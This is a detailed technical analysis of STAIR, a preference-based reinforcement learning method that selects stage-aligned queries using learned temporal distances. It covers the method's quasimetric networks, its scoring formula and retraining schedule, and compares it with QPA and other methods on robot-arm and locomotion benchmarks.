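$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H_{xz}}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H_{xw}}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H_{wz}}\big],$$

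where the subscripts mark the start and end of each journey. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality.

Their main theorem covers a harder case, in which the distance is the smallest that any policy can achieve. Their distance also includes actions, so it can measure how hard it is to reach a goal after a particular action, which an agent needs to know when choosing what to do. STAIR's distance leaves out actions and depends on the current policy instead of the best possible one. A fixed policy turns the task into a process with no choice of action, so the relevant result for STAIR is a corollary about such processes.

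The network's design enforces the inequality. Both STAIR and Myers and colleagues use a metric residual network, which computes two sets of features for each state, $h$ and $g$, and combines them as

$$d(x,y) = \max_i \max\big(0,\; h_i(x) - h_i(y)\big) + \lVert g(x) - g(y) \rVert.$$

The $g$ part is an ordinary symmetric distance, and the $h$ part counts a difference in only one direction. If a feature is 3 for an open window and 1 for a closed one, it can add 2 to the distance from open to closed but nothing to the distance from closed to open.

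The triangle inequality matters because a query usually pairs clips from different trajectories. The training data may contain no trajectory from one clip to the other, but if the network has learned that $x$ is 0.2 from $w$ and $w$ is 0.3 from $y$, the distance from $x$ to $y$ can't exceed 0.5. Myers and colleagues tested whether their distance could combine trajectories in this way on a flat navigation task. An agent using it reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In the largest of three mazes for a simulated walking robot, on one of two data sets, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 49% for a contrastive method without the quasimetric structure. These experiments used the distance to choose actions, so they support its accuracy but don't test whether it groups states into stages.

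The proof assumes a discrete set of states, which is a limitation for robots. An arm whose state is 39 continuous numbers will practically never return to exactly the same state, so the formula, taken literally, makes almost every distance infinite. The network presumably learns how hard it is to reach a state that it can't easily distinguish from the target. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that this can work. They rewarded an agent for reaching states far from those it had already visited in the same attempt, and added random noise so that no two states were identical. A method that counts visits to each state failed completely, while the one based on temporal distance still explored well.

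In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a symmetric version of the distance performed almost as well as the directional one. They attribute this to agents being able to reverse most moves in such environments, which may not be true of grasping a handle or opening a window.

### Other ways to learn a distance

Jiang and colleagues also summarise the weaknesses of earlier approaches:

- Time-contrastive networks place states that are close in time near each other and push other states apart. This resembles STAIR's training, but without the special structure of the score the resulting distances often violate the triangle inequality.
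- Laplacian representations treat the possible moves between states as a graph and derive coordinates from its overall shape. Training them can be unstable.
- Quasimetric reinforcement learning limits the distance between neighbouring states and spreads all other states as far apart as it can, so that distances reflect the shortest route. It relies heavily on the assumption that each action always has the same result.

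Several newer methods try to learn the shortest possible distance more accurately. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that contrastive learning recovers the distance for the policy that collected the data, not for the best policy. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) constrains how distances may depend on actions, and aims to learn optimal distances from imperfect behaviour even when outcomes involve chance.

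An optimal distance is clearly better for an agent that has to reach goals, but it may not be better for finding stages. An optimal policy would grasp the handle at once, so an optimal distance would place the states before and after the grasp close together, even if the actual agent struggled to grasp it. STAIR needs the distance under the agent's own policy, so that states separated by a difficult transition are far apart.

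Long distances are hard to estimate because few trajectories cover them. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) first fits short distances, then longer ones, using the network's own estimates as part of the training target. This could also help STAIR estimate distances between states that are far apart. However, the method penalises overestimates more than underestimates, so it again favours the shortest routes in the data over the agent's typical behaviour.

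### When the network learns the wrong thing

Changing how the program chooses negatives may matter more for STAIR. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) studies Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze. The walls differ from puzzle to puzzle but never move during an attempt, so when all the negatives come from other trajectories, a network can find the true partner by looking for the same walls. A network trained this way matched pairs with nearly 100% accuracy, but its distances correlated only weakly with the actual number of steps. Because the walls identified almost every match, minimizing the loss barely required the network to learn the order of events within a puzzle.

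The remedy is to include several pairs from each trajectory in a batch. Some negatives then have the same walls as the true partner, so the network has to use the positions of the player and boxes. With this change, the distances followed the number of steps much better. States from different puzzles also received similar representations when they were at similar points in the solution, which is close to what matching stages requires. Two pairs per trajectory worked well in every setting Ziarko and colleagues tried. They also report better temporal structure on robotic tasks, although most of their experiments involved puzzles.

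STAIR may well have the same problem. In several of its test tasks, the simulator places the window or door at random, so the window's position could serve the same purpose as the walls in Sokoban. An attempt with the window in one place can never lead to a state with the window elsewhere. The exact distance between those states is therefore infinite, even if the arm is reaching for the handle in both. Luan and colleagues take their negatives from other trajectories and do not report a version that also uses negatives from the same one. Testing such a version would take little work, since Ziarko and colleagues needed to change only a few lines of code.

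Rarely visited states are a more basic difficulty. The formula for the optimal score holds for exact probabilities and very large batches, but a network learns from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the arm grasps the handle in 2% of attempts and the training data contain 50 attempts. There is a 36% chance that none of them succeeds, and then any distance to a state after the grasp is a guess based on other states. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated chance of grasping is 2%, and if two succeed, it is 4%. That one extra success would reduce the estimated distance by 0.69, as much as removing 69 steps whose outcome is certain.

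The problem is likely to be worst early in training, when the arm has seldom pulled the handle and the distance network has very few examples from which to estimate the distance between reaching and pulling. STAIR adds to the problem by discarding the network's older training data to keep up with the changing policy, which leaves fewer attempts to learn from.

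## How are comparable segments chosen?

The trained network measures the distance between two states, but a query consists of two clips, each 50 steps long in STAIR, so STAIR first needs a distance between clips. It then weighs that distance against ensemble disagreement, because comparing two clips from the same stage provides little information if the reward models already agree about them.

### A distance between two clips

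Luan and colleagues use only the first and last state of each clip. If the first clip runs from $a$ to $a'$ and the second from $b$ to $b'$, the quadrilateral distance is the average of four temporal distances:

$$d_{\text{stage}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\,d(a,b) + d(a',b') + d(a,b') + d(a',b)\,\big].$$

The name comes from a drawing in which the four states are the corners of a quadrilateral. Two of the distances are sides, one joining the clips' starts and the other joining their ends. The other two are diagonals, each joining the start of one clip to the end of the other.

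The side terms are small if the two clips start in similar situations and end in similar situations. With these terms alone, two clips that both begin with reaching and end with pulling would count as comparable, and a teacher would have to weigh the reach against the pull. Luan and colleagues add the diagonal terms, which compare the start of one clip with the end of the other, to favour clips that stay within one stage. These terms are small if the clips start in similar situations and neither progresses far.

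The result is a single number rather than a stage label. STAIR has no threshold below which two clips belong to the same stage, so pairs differ only in how close their clips are. Luan and colleagues mention clustering as another way to avoid defining stages by hand, but they consider it complex and think it needs too much data.

How well this number tracks stages depends on what the agent can do. Take a made-up task of 100 steps, in which the arm reaches during steps 0 to 49 and pulls during steps 50 to 99, always along the same route. Each step adds about 0.01 to a distance, as it does with a discount of 0.99. Now compare three agents:

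- The free agent moves reliably in both directions.
- The struggling agent gets across the boundary between reaching and pulling, in either direction, in only 5% of attempts. This adds 3.0 to any distance that crosses the boundary.
- The one-way agent moves forward reliably but never goes back, and the network gives every backward journey a distance of 3.

The quadrilateral distances are then:

| First clip | Second clip | Free agent | Struggling agent | One-way agent |
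|---|---|---|---|---|
| reaching (0–49) | reaching (0–49) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| half and half (25–74) | half and half (25–74) | 0.25 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| reaching (0–49) | pulling (50–99) | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| pulling (50–99) | reaching (0–49) | 0.50 | 3.50 | 3.00 |

For the struggling agent, the distance ranks pairs of clips as Luan and colleagues want. Two reaching clips are closest, two clips that both cross the boundary are further apart, and a reaching clip and a pulling clip are furthest apart.

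For the free agent, two clips that cross the boundary are exactly as close as two that stay within the reaching stage. The diagonal terms measure how far the arm travels in each clip. All clips have the same number of steps, so a steadily moving arm travels equally far in each, and crossing a boundary doesn't change these terms.

The diagonal terms therefore also favour clips in which little happens. The distance between two clips of an arm hovering in the same place is nearly zero, while the distance between two successful reaches is 0.25. If the arm hovers just before the handle in one clip and holds the handle without moving in the other, all four distances may be about 0.01, even though the clips come from different stages.

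In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid such clips by preferring ones in which the robot clearly moves. They warn that a nearly motionless clip may be selected because the reward models are uncertain about it, even though it does little for learning and may lead to wrong labels. The tests of *LEMUR* also support this concern, since the amount of behaviour in each query mattered more than the choice of segments. But those tests varied the length of the clips, which STAIR keeps fixed. Luan and colleagues do not report how much movement there is in the clips STAIR selects, so it's unclear how serious this problem is in practice.

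### The order of the clips

All four terms in the formula measure temporal distance from the first clip to the second. This distance can be different in the opposite direction, so swapping the clips can change the result, even though the teacher is still comparing the same two clips.

For the one-way agent, a reaching clip followed by a pulling clip has a distance of 0.50, because every endpoint of the pulling clip lies ahead of every endpoint of the reaching clip. In the opposite order, the distance is 3.00, because all four journeys between endpoints run backwards. STAIR draws its pairs at random, so whether these clips count as similar depends partly on which one it draws first.

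More seriously, two identical reaching clips have a distance of 0.87, compared with 0.50 for reaching followed by pulling. One of the diagonals between the reaching clips runs from the end of one reach back to the start of the other, a transition this agent never makes. The formula therefore ranks a pair from different stages ahead of a perfectly aligned pair.

The 3 is invented, and a real network may give backward journeys a smaller distance, particularly while the agent still wanders back and forth. Luan and colleagues also found that people judged STAIR's queries to be stage-aligned more often than PEBBLE's, so the learned distance presumably works better than the one in this example. But an agent that has become good at opening windows is more like the one-way agent than a beginner is.

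Averaging the distances for both orders would be a simple fix. The distance between the two reaching clips would stay at 0.87, while the distance between the reaching and pulling clips would rise to 1.75. Luan and colleagues do not describe this step.

### What Proposition 5 guarantees

Luan and colleagues offer a theoretical argument, Proposition 5, that aligned clips get smaller distances. It assumes that every state belongs to exactly one stage. It also assumes three limits on the temporal distance between states:

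- Two states in the same stage are at most $w$ apart.
- Two states in different stages are at least $b$ apart, where $b$ is greater than zero.
- No two states are more than $m$ apart.

The proof then counts how many of the four terms cross a boundary. Each term that does is at least $b$ and at most $m$, while each of the others lies between 0 and $w$. For the free agent, $w$ is 0.49, $b$ is 0.01 and $m$ is 0.99, which gives the ranges in the last column:

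| Position of the endpoints | Lower bound | Upper bound | Free agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four in one stage | $0$ | $w$ | 0 to 0.49 |
| both starts in one stage, both ends in another | $b/2$ | $(w+m)/2$ | 0.005 to 0.74 |
| both starts in one stage, the ends in two others | $3b/4$ | $(w+3m)/4$ | 0.0075 to 0.87 |
| no stage shared between the clips | $b$ | $m$ | 0.01 to 0.99 |

Both bounds increase with each row if $m > w$. Luan and colleagues conclude that stage-aligned queries have smaller distances. But the ranges overlap almost completely, so the bounds don't determine which of two pairs has the smaller distance. For example, a pair with no shared stage can have a distance of 0.02 while a pair entirely within one stage has a distance of 0.40.

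The problem is $b$, the smallest distance between states in different stages. An arm can finish reaching at one step and start pulling at the next, so the two states are only about 0.01 apart. The proposition requires only that $b$ be greater than zero, so a distance of 0.01 meets the condition even though it is too small to separate the stages.

Every pair within one stage is guaranteed to be closer than every pair in the other rows only if $b$ is more than twice $w$, meaning that the easiest crossing into another stage is more than twice as hard as the hardest journey within a stage. The struggling agent meets this condition, since its $b$ is about 3.0 and its $w$ is 0.49. The proposition is therefore informative when each new stage is an obstacle for the agent, but gives very little information once the agent crosses easily.

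If the agent can't go back, the exact distance from the end of a reach to its beginning is infinite, although both states belong to the same stage, so no finite $w$ exists. A network always gives finite distances, but the proof doesn't ensure that they are smaller within stages than between them.

The table also omits a common kind of pair, in which one clip stays in reaching while the other moves from reaching to pulling. Two of the four terms cross the boundary, so the bounds are the same as when both clips cross it. Many clips are likely to contain a boundary, because each lasts 50 steps and an expert completes the tasks in about 100.

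### Weighing alignment against disagreement

STAIR combines the distance between clips with the disagreement of the reward models in one score:

$$I = (c_{\text{stage}} - d_{\text{stage}})(c_{\text{state}} + d_{\text{state}}).$$

Here $d_{\text{state}}$ is the ensemble disagreement about the pair. STAIR rescales $d_{\text{stage}}$ and $d_{\text{state}}$ to between 0 and 1. The constants $c_{\text{stage}}$ and $c_{\text{state}}$ control how much each affects the score. The score is high if the clips are close together and the models disagree about them.

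Lee and colleagues point out in B-Pref that finding the best set of queries is computationally intractable, so methods of this kind search a random sample instead. STAIR follows the same procedure as disagreement sampling, but it ranks the randomly drawn pairs by this score. It sends the highest-scoring pairs to the teacher, 50 at a time in the robot-arm tasks. Because STAIR scores each pair separately, it can choose 50 very similar pairs.

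Suppose pair A has a $d_{\text{stage}}$ of 0.1 and a $d_{\text{state}}$ of 0.2, so its clips are well aligned but the models mostly agree about them. Pair B has a $d_{\text{stage}}$ of 0.9 and a $d_{\text{state}}$ of 0.6, so its clips are poorly aligned and the models disagree much more. With the defaults listed by Luan and colleagues, 2 for $c_{\text{stage}}$ and 0.1 for $c_{\text{state}}$, A scores 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57 and B scores 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, so STAIR ranks B higher despite its poor alignment. If $c_{\text{stage}}$ is 1, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher.

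By default, disagreement can change a pair's score much more than alignment can. The alignment factor ranges from 1 to 2, so perfect alignment can at most double a score, while the disagreement factor ranges from 0.1 to 1.1, an elevenfold difference. If $c_{\text{stage}}$ is set to 1 instead, the alignment factor falls to zero for the most distant pair, so STAIR can't rank that pair above any other, however much the models disagree. The default only favours aligned queries, although Luan and colleagues describe their method as filtering out misaligned ones.

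That lean can still have a large effect, because STAIR chooses from a whole batch. Suppose the batch contains ten candidates for every query, with both measures spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to each other. The average $d_{\text{stage}}$ would be 0.5 in the batch but about 0.20 among the pairs chosen under the default, or about 0.14 with $c_{\text{stage}}$ at 1. A large batch contains plenty of pairs that are both well aligned and uncertain, so STAIR seldom has to choose between pairs like A and B.

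Real values are unlikely to be so evenly spread, and the outcome depends on the number of candidates in the batch and the method of rescaling, neither of which Luan and colleagues give. With more candidates, STAIR can select more strictly on both measures. If the program rescales by setting the smallest distance in each batch to 0 and the largest to 1, a single extreme pair can make alignment almost irrelevant. For example, if one pair has a distance of 10 and all the others lie between 0.2 and 0.6, rescaling puts those others between 0 and 0.04, so under the default their alignment factors differ by only 2%. Rescaling by rank would avoid this.

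The two parts of the score may also overlap. *S-EPOA* (2024), an earlier method by several of the same researchers, includes a proof that disagreement rises as the true rewards of two clips get closer. The proof assumes that each model estimates a clip's total reward with random errors of the same typical size for every clip. For example, if the true totals are equal and three models estimate the difference as −1, 0 and 1, the variance of their preference probabilities is 0.036. If the true difference is 5 and the estimates are 4, 5 and 6, all three probabilities are close to 1 and their variance is only 0.00004.

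When stage reward bias is strong, pulling clips earn much more reward than reaching clips. Once the reward models have learned this, their predictions should agree on most pairs that combine the two, so disagreement sampling would already avoid many of them. Early in training, or when the agent has just reached a new stage, the models may make much larger errors on unfamiliar clips. Disagreement about cross-stage pairs could then be high despite the large difference in reward, and the alignment factor would have more effect on which pairs are chosen.

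### How much the constants matter

Luan and colleagues tested four combinations of the constants on two MetaWorld tasks, opening a door and sweeping a block into a hole. A scripted teacher gave 5,000 answers for the door and 10,000 for the block. The table shows the success rates, with standard deviations, next to the scores of pairs A and B:

| $c_{\text{stage}}$ | $c_{\text{state}}$ | Score of A | Score of B | Opening a door (%) | Sweeping a block (%) |
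|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 99.91 ± 0.07 | 87.81 ± 7.57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 99.53 ± 0.44 | 92.31 ± 2.28 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 91.08 ± 3.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 98.67 ± 1.14 | 93.58 ± 4.82 |

The default is the only one of the four combinations that ranks B above A, yet it does about as well as the others. Luan and colleagues take the results as evidence that STAIR is robust to the choice of constants. The door-opening task is weak evidence for this, because every combination succeeds almost every time. On the block task, the success rates differ by up to 6 percentage points, but with five runs per combination and standard deviations of 2 to 8 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

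The batch calculation suggests why the constants might make little difference. With ten evenly spread candidates per query, the average $d_{\text{stage}}$ of the chosen pairs would be between about 0.12 and 0.20 for all four combinations. Even settings that rank A and B differently may therefore result in fairly similar queries to the teacher.

More extreme values would be more informative. Increasing $c_{\text{stage}}$ makes differences in alignment matter less, until the ranking is the same as in ordinary disagreement sampling, while increasing $c_{\text{state}}$ makes the ranking depend more on alignment alone. Testing large values of each would show how much alignment contributes and whether relying on it too heavily does harm, for example by selecting clips in which the arm hardly moves.

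### Other ways to compare stages

Luan and colleagues also replaced the quadrilateral distance with two simpler measures. Both give every state a position on a single line, so each clip covers an interval. Timestep uses the state's step number in its trajectory, while STAIR (ISR) uses the temporal distance between the state and the start of its trajectory.

Both versions compare the intervals with the Interval Span Ratio, or ISR. If the first clip runs from $l_0$ to $u_0$ and the second from $l_1$ to $u_1$, and the first starts no later than the second, the ratio is

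$$\text{ISR} = \frac{u_0 - l_1}{u_1 - l_0}.$$

The numerator is the overlap between the clips, or the negative of the gap between them if they don't overlap. The denominator is the length from the start of the first clip to the end of the second. Two clips that both cover steps 0 to 49 have a ratio of 1. If the second covers steps 25 to 74, the ratio is 0.32, and if it covers steps 50 to 99, the ratio is −0.01.

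The published formula therefore gives larger values to clips that are better aligned, although Luan and colleagues call it a measure of stage difference. If they replaced $d_{\text{stage}}$ with it in the score without reversing it, the program would have favoured the least aligned pairs, putting both versions at an unfair disadvantage. They may well have reversed it in the experiments, but they do not mention this in the paper.

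The ratio also gives odd values when one interval lies inside the other. If the first clip runs from 0 to 0.5 and the second from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio is 2, twice the value for two identical clips. Intervals can nest this way with STAIR (ISR), because a clip of a fast-moving arm covers a longer interval than a clip of a slow one. Timestep clips all have the same number of steps, so one interval can lie inside another only if the two are identical.

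Luan and colleagues report that STAIR did better than both versions, but they show the results only in a graph, without numbers. They suggest that a single line is too simple to represent the differences between stages, whereas the quadrilateral distance works in two dimensions. In other words, the quadrilateral distance compares the states of the two clips directly. After 30 steps, one arm may be at the handle while another has wandered to the far side of the table. Timestep places both at the same position, and STAIR (ISR) may too if the two places are equally hard to reach from the start, even though the direct distance between them can be large.

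This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because Timestep differs from STAIR in both how it locates a state and how it compares two clips. STAIR (ISR) keeps temporal distance but measures it from the start of each trajectory and uses the ratio, so its weaker results could come from either change. Luan and colleagues didn't test the quadrilateral formula with timestep differences instead of temporal distances, which would show whether the learned distance is needed. They also didn't test it without the diagonal terms, which would show whether favouring clips that cover little ground helps or hurts.

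## How do the inferred stages change as the policy changes?

Step numbers also have a weakness as a measure of stage because they depend on how skilled the agent was at the time. Suppose a beginner takes 60 steps to reach the window handle and a skilled arm takes 30. At step 40, the beginner is still reaching, while the skilled arm is already pulling. A program that matches clips by step number would pair the two. It would also treat the beginner's step 50 and the skilled arm's step 20 as far apart, although both show reaching.

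This matters more because STAIR, like PEBBLE, is an off-policy method. The agent keeps learning from experience that earlier versions of its policy collected, and queries come from the same memory. Luan and colleagues point out that a step number cannot be updated afterwards, because it only records when something happened in one attempt.

A learned distance can also go out of date, but a newly trained network can recompute distances for clips of any age because the network needs only their states. PEBBLE similarly gives old steps new rewards.

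### Retraining the distance network

STAIR keeps the usual large buffer of experience and adds a small one for the distance network alone. Each iteration of its algorithm has four parts:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the new experience in both buffers.
2. If a feedback session is due and the budget of answers isn't spent, the program draws candidate pairs from the large buffer and scores them with the current distance network. The teacher answers the chosen queries, and the program refits the reward model.
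3. Every $K_{\text{SD}}$ iterations, the program retrains the distance network on the small buffer and then empties that buffer.
4. The program relabels the large buffer with the new rewards and updates the policy.

The default for $K_{\text{SD}}$ is 1, so retraining happens in every iteration. It is unclear how much experience that involves, because $K_{\text{SD}}$ and the feedback interval must use different units. Luan and colleagues list a feedback session every 5,000 iterations for the robot-arm tasks, which suggests that an iteration there is a single step of the arm. If $K_{\text{SD}}$ used the same unit, the small buffer would hold only one step at each retraining, but contrastive learning needs pairs of states from several attempts.

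If the network were retrained once per feedback session and each attempt lasted 500 steps, it would learn from ten new attempts each time, or fewer if retraining were more frequent. An arm that grasps the handle in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of never grasping it in ten.

Emptying the buffer doesn't erase what the network has already learned, because the algorithm updates the existing network and never resets it. Earlier policies therefore still have some influence, particularly for states that the agent no longer visits.

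Refitting a distance to the current policy predates STAIR. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) alternated between learning a distance from recent attempts and training the policy to reduce its distance to a goal. They list the need for fresh data among the method's main limitations, although it didn't seem to slow learning much. A real robot hand learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours, about as fast as with a hand-tuned reward.

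Their distance is the average number of steps between two states, counting only attempts that visit both. If an arm grasps the handle in two steps but succeeds in only 5% of attempts, the distance across the grasp would be 2, the same as for an expert that always succeeds in two steps. STAIR's distance, by contrast, shrinks as the arm becomes more reliable.

### Does frequent retraining help?

Luan and colleagues tried several values of $K_{\text{SD}}$ and found that STAIR performed worse when it retrained the distance network less often. They show this in a graph but don't give the numbers in the text. They conclude that the distance has to be updated as the policy changes.

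Less frequent retraining probably has other effects, though. The network may get less training overall, and its training starts later, so the first queries may depend on an untrained network. A fairer test would retrain the network equally often in two versions of STAIR and empty the small buffer in only one of them. Any difference would then come from the age of the data.

The result is also a little puzzling if the distance is meant to identify the reaching and pulling stages, which stay the same however skilled the arm becomes. The distance between states before and after the grasp shrinks with practice, so an outdated distance separates the two stages better than the current one. If updated distances still lead to better learning, the benefit may come from something other than recovering fixed stages, such as better estimates for states the agent has only recently begun to reach.

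### Queries that follow the agent's progress

STAIR also does well on walking and running, which Luan and colleagues regard as single-stage tasks. They suggest this is because the method creates an implicit curriculum, in which the questions put to the teacher move from basic skills to more advanced ones without anyone planning the order.

In the STAIR paper's example, a four-legged robot falls often early in training, so clips from before and after a fall are close in temporal distance. STAIR might then favour questions that compare these clips, and the robot learns from the answers to stay upright. Once it is stable, it seldom goes from standing to lying, so the temporal distance between clips of the two grows. STAIR then moves on to pairs that show different ways of moving, and the robot improves its gait.

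Made-up numbers show how large the change could be. Suppose a beginner falls after 20 steps in 90% of attempts and a skilled robot does so in 2%, and that otherwise neither falls. The table sets this beside the earlier example of grasping the window handle, both with a discount of 0.99:

| Journey | Beginner | Skilled agent |
|---|---|---|
| from standing to fallen | 0.31 | 4.11 |
| from just before the grasp to just after it | 3.02 | 0.02 |

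As training goes on, the distance between standing and lying grows for the quadruped because it learns to avoid falling, while the distance between reaching and pulling shrinks for the arm because it learns to grasp. STAIR would therefore become more likely to compare reaching with pulling, at least when the reaching clip comes first. This means the curriculum explanation doesn't directly apply to the multi-stage tasks for which Luan and colleagues designed the method.

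If the quadruped can't get up after a fall early in training, a standing clip and a fallen clip are close only when the standing clip comes first. If the robot later stops falling, the small buffer no longer contains any fallen states. Training then doesn't directly increase the network's estimate of their distance from standing, although the exact distance is infinite. The shift in distance works best while falls are becoming rare but still happen. Clips of two different gaits are close only if the current policy still moves between them.

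Even if the questions shift as Luan and colleagues describe, ensemble disagreement might be the cause. Once the reward models all rank standing above lying down, disagreement sampling would also stop selecting questions about falls. Luan and colleagues present the curriculum as an explanation and leave further study of it to future work.

This explanation would be fairly easy to test. In the quadruped tasks, the teacher gives 2,000 answers in ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart, so any curriculum has to unfold within about 200,000 steps. For each session, a program could use the tilt of the robot's body to count the queries in which exactly one clip shows a fallen robot. It could then compare the share of such queries among those STAIR selects with the shares among random pairs from the same memory and among the pairs disagreement sampling would choose. If the explanation is right, STAIR's share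 should be higher than both at first and lower later.

That would show that the questions change, but not that the change helps. To test whether it helps, one could take the distance network from the end of a successful run and use it throughout a new one. Questions comparing standing with lying would then score poorly from the start. If the robot still learned just as quickly, the timing of these questions could hardly explain STAIR's performance.

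### Recent clips and recent distances

A simpler way to keep questions relevant is to ask only about recent behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that queries chosen to improve the reward model as a whole often concern behaviour the agent no longer shows, a problem it calls query-policy misalignment. Its method, QPA, draws queries at random from the latest attempts, usually the last ten. QPA also takes half of the policy's training experience from these attempts, so the agent practises where the teacher has just given feedback.

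To check for this problem, Hu and colleagues calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the clips that PEBBLE had selected at each feedback session in three walking and running tasks. The likelihood was low. Restricting PEBBLE's queries to recent attempts raised it substantially, and the agents also learned faster. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole memory instead of from recent attempts.

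They also give a mathematical reason for focusing on recent behaviour. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the steps that the current policy takes. If the program's estimate of the policy's value under that learned reward is off by at most $\alpha$, its total error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first part is 10. The bound excludes errors about behaviour the agent no longer shows. But the bound applies to evaluating the current policy, and to improve that policy the agent also needs to know the reward for actions it rarely takes.

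The gains from QPA were clearest in locomotion. With 100 answers, a two-legged walker trained with QPA reached an average return of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE. On a door-opening task with 3,000 answers, QPA succeeded in 84% of attempts and PEBBLE in 80%, but the standard deviations were about 15 and 40 points respectively, so the difference could easily be chance. These figures are for the full method, which also creates extra training examples by cutting shorter segments from each answered query.

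As the policy changes, QPA updates which clips can be compared, while STAIR updates the distances it uses to match clips. QPA doesn't match clips, so it can pair reaching with pulling from the same recent attempt. STAIR can use old clips, so it could pair two clumsy reaches from early in training. The resulting preference would be between two behaviors the policy no longer produces.

Hartikainen and colleagues warn that a learned distance is meaningful only for states like those in its training data. STAIR trains its network on fresh attempts, so its distances are likely to be least reliable for the oldest clips, which most need rescoring.

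How old those clips can be depends on the size of the memory. Hu and colleagues list a limit of 100 for PEBBLE's query buffer, which stores whole attempts. STAIR builds on the same code, and Luan and colleagues mention no other limit. If STAIR keeps this one, it never rescores clips from more than 100 attempts ago, and it differs less from QPA in practice than it appears to from the two descriptions.

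The two methods could be combined by drawing candidate clips from the last few dozen attempts and ranking them by temporal distance. The network and the clips would then come from the same period. Luan and colleagues compare STAIR with QPA but don't report a combination. Combining them would need care, because Hu and colleagues suspect that clips from a very small buffer are too similar to be informative, and ranking by temporal distance would select the most similar ones.

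### New stages and old answers

Until the arm first pulls the handle, the network has no evidence about pulling, but this does little harm because there are no pulling clips to ask about. After the first pull, the only pulling clip has no partner from its own stage, so every query that includes it compares different stages. If the grasp is still difficult, the distance counts against those queries, even though they cover new behavior. Strong disagreement between the reward models could still lead STAIR to choose one, particularly with its default constants.

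To handle new stages, Hartikainen and colleagues instead had a person look at the final states of several recent attempts and pick the one closest to the goal. The agent then learned to reach that state and explored from there, so each choice could take it further into the task. Ten choices were enough for it to learn the valve task. This method works when only progress towards a final state matters, but the agent doesn't learn from these choices whether one way of turning the valve is better than another.

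STAIR continues to fit the reward model to all the answers from earlier sessions, and gives them the same weight as new ones. A scripted teacher's old answers stay correct, since the true reward hasn't changed. But STAIR chose those questions using an older distance, and the two clips in a question may no longer count as close. STAIR could rescore the answered queries and give more weight to those that are still well aligned, although nobody has shown that this would help.

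Retraining the distance network can affect the questions only while answers remain in the budget. The window-opening task has a budget of 2,000 answers and uses 50 every 5,000 steps, so the budget runs out after about 200,000 steps. The published algorithm keeps retraining the network after that but doesn't use the result.

### Recorded data without a current policy

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and collects no new ones. The recordings may come from several people or programs of different skill. STAIR's procedure doesn't carry over directly because it needs new experience to refill its small buffer.

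Contrastive learning would still give a distance, but for the mixture of policies behind the recordings. Suppose half of the recordings come from the arm that grasps the handle in 5% of attempts and half from the expert. The grasp then succeeds in 52.5% of the recordings, which gives a distance of 0.66 across it, and this matches neither the beginner's distance nor the expert's. Adding more expert recordings would bring the stages closer together even though the task hadn't changed.

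One alternative is the smallest distance that any policy could achieve. It doesn't depend on who made the recordings and would stay fixed during training, but it wouldn't reflect how difficult the grasp is. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* proves that its method converges to this distance if the data cover all states and actions, which few robot recordings come close to doing.

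Another possibility is to estimate the distance under the policy the agent is learning, using only the recordings. This would come closest to what STAIR does online, but the program must predict where the new policy would lead without trying it, usually by building each estimate on other estimates. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* notes that errors in such methods accumulate over long tasks, and that learning the distance of the recorded behaviour often works better in practice. For offline data, somewhat blurred but stable stages may therefore be more useful than stages meant to follow the policy.

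## How strong is the evidence that stage alignment helps?

The most direct evidence for STAIR is a benchmark of ten simulated tasks that Luan and colleagues ran themselves. In seven of the tasks a robot arm handles an object, and they treat these as multi-stage. In the other three a simulated body walks or runs, and they treat these as single-stage. A scripted teacher answers every query correctly from the true reward until the budget runs out:

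| Task | Collection | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| opening a door | MetaWorld | 5,000 or 10,000 |
| sweeping a block into a hole | MetaWorld | 10,000 or 20,000 |
| unlocking a door | MetaWorld | 5,000 |
| opening a faucet | MetaWorld | 3,000 |
| opening a window | MetaWorld | 2,000 |
| closing a window | MetaWorld | 2,000 |
| pushing a green button | RoboDesk | 1,000 |
| walking on four legs | DMControl | 2,000 |
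| running on four legs | DMControl | 2,000 |
| running on two legs | DMControl | 1,000 |

Luan and colleagues compared STAIR with PEBBLE and four methods that improve on PEBBLE in other ways. RUNE gives the agent a small extra reward for behaviour on which the reward models' predictions differ. MRN adjusts the reward model partly by how well the agent's estimates of value fit the teacher's answers. RIME is designed to detect answers that are probably wrong, and QPA limits questions to the agent's latest attempts. For reference, Luan and colleagues also trained an agent directly on the true reward. They ran each method five times per task, from different random starting points.

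Luan and colleagues report that STAIR did better than the five other methods on all seven arm tasks and came close to 100% success on most of them. It also learned faster. When opening a door or a window, for example, it reached a stable, high success rate earlier than the others.

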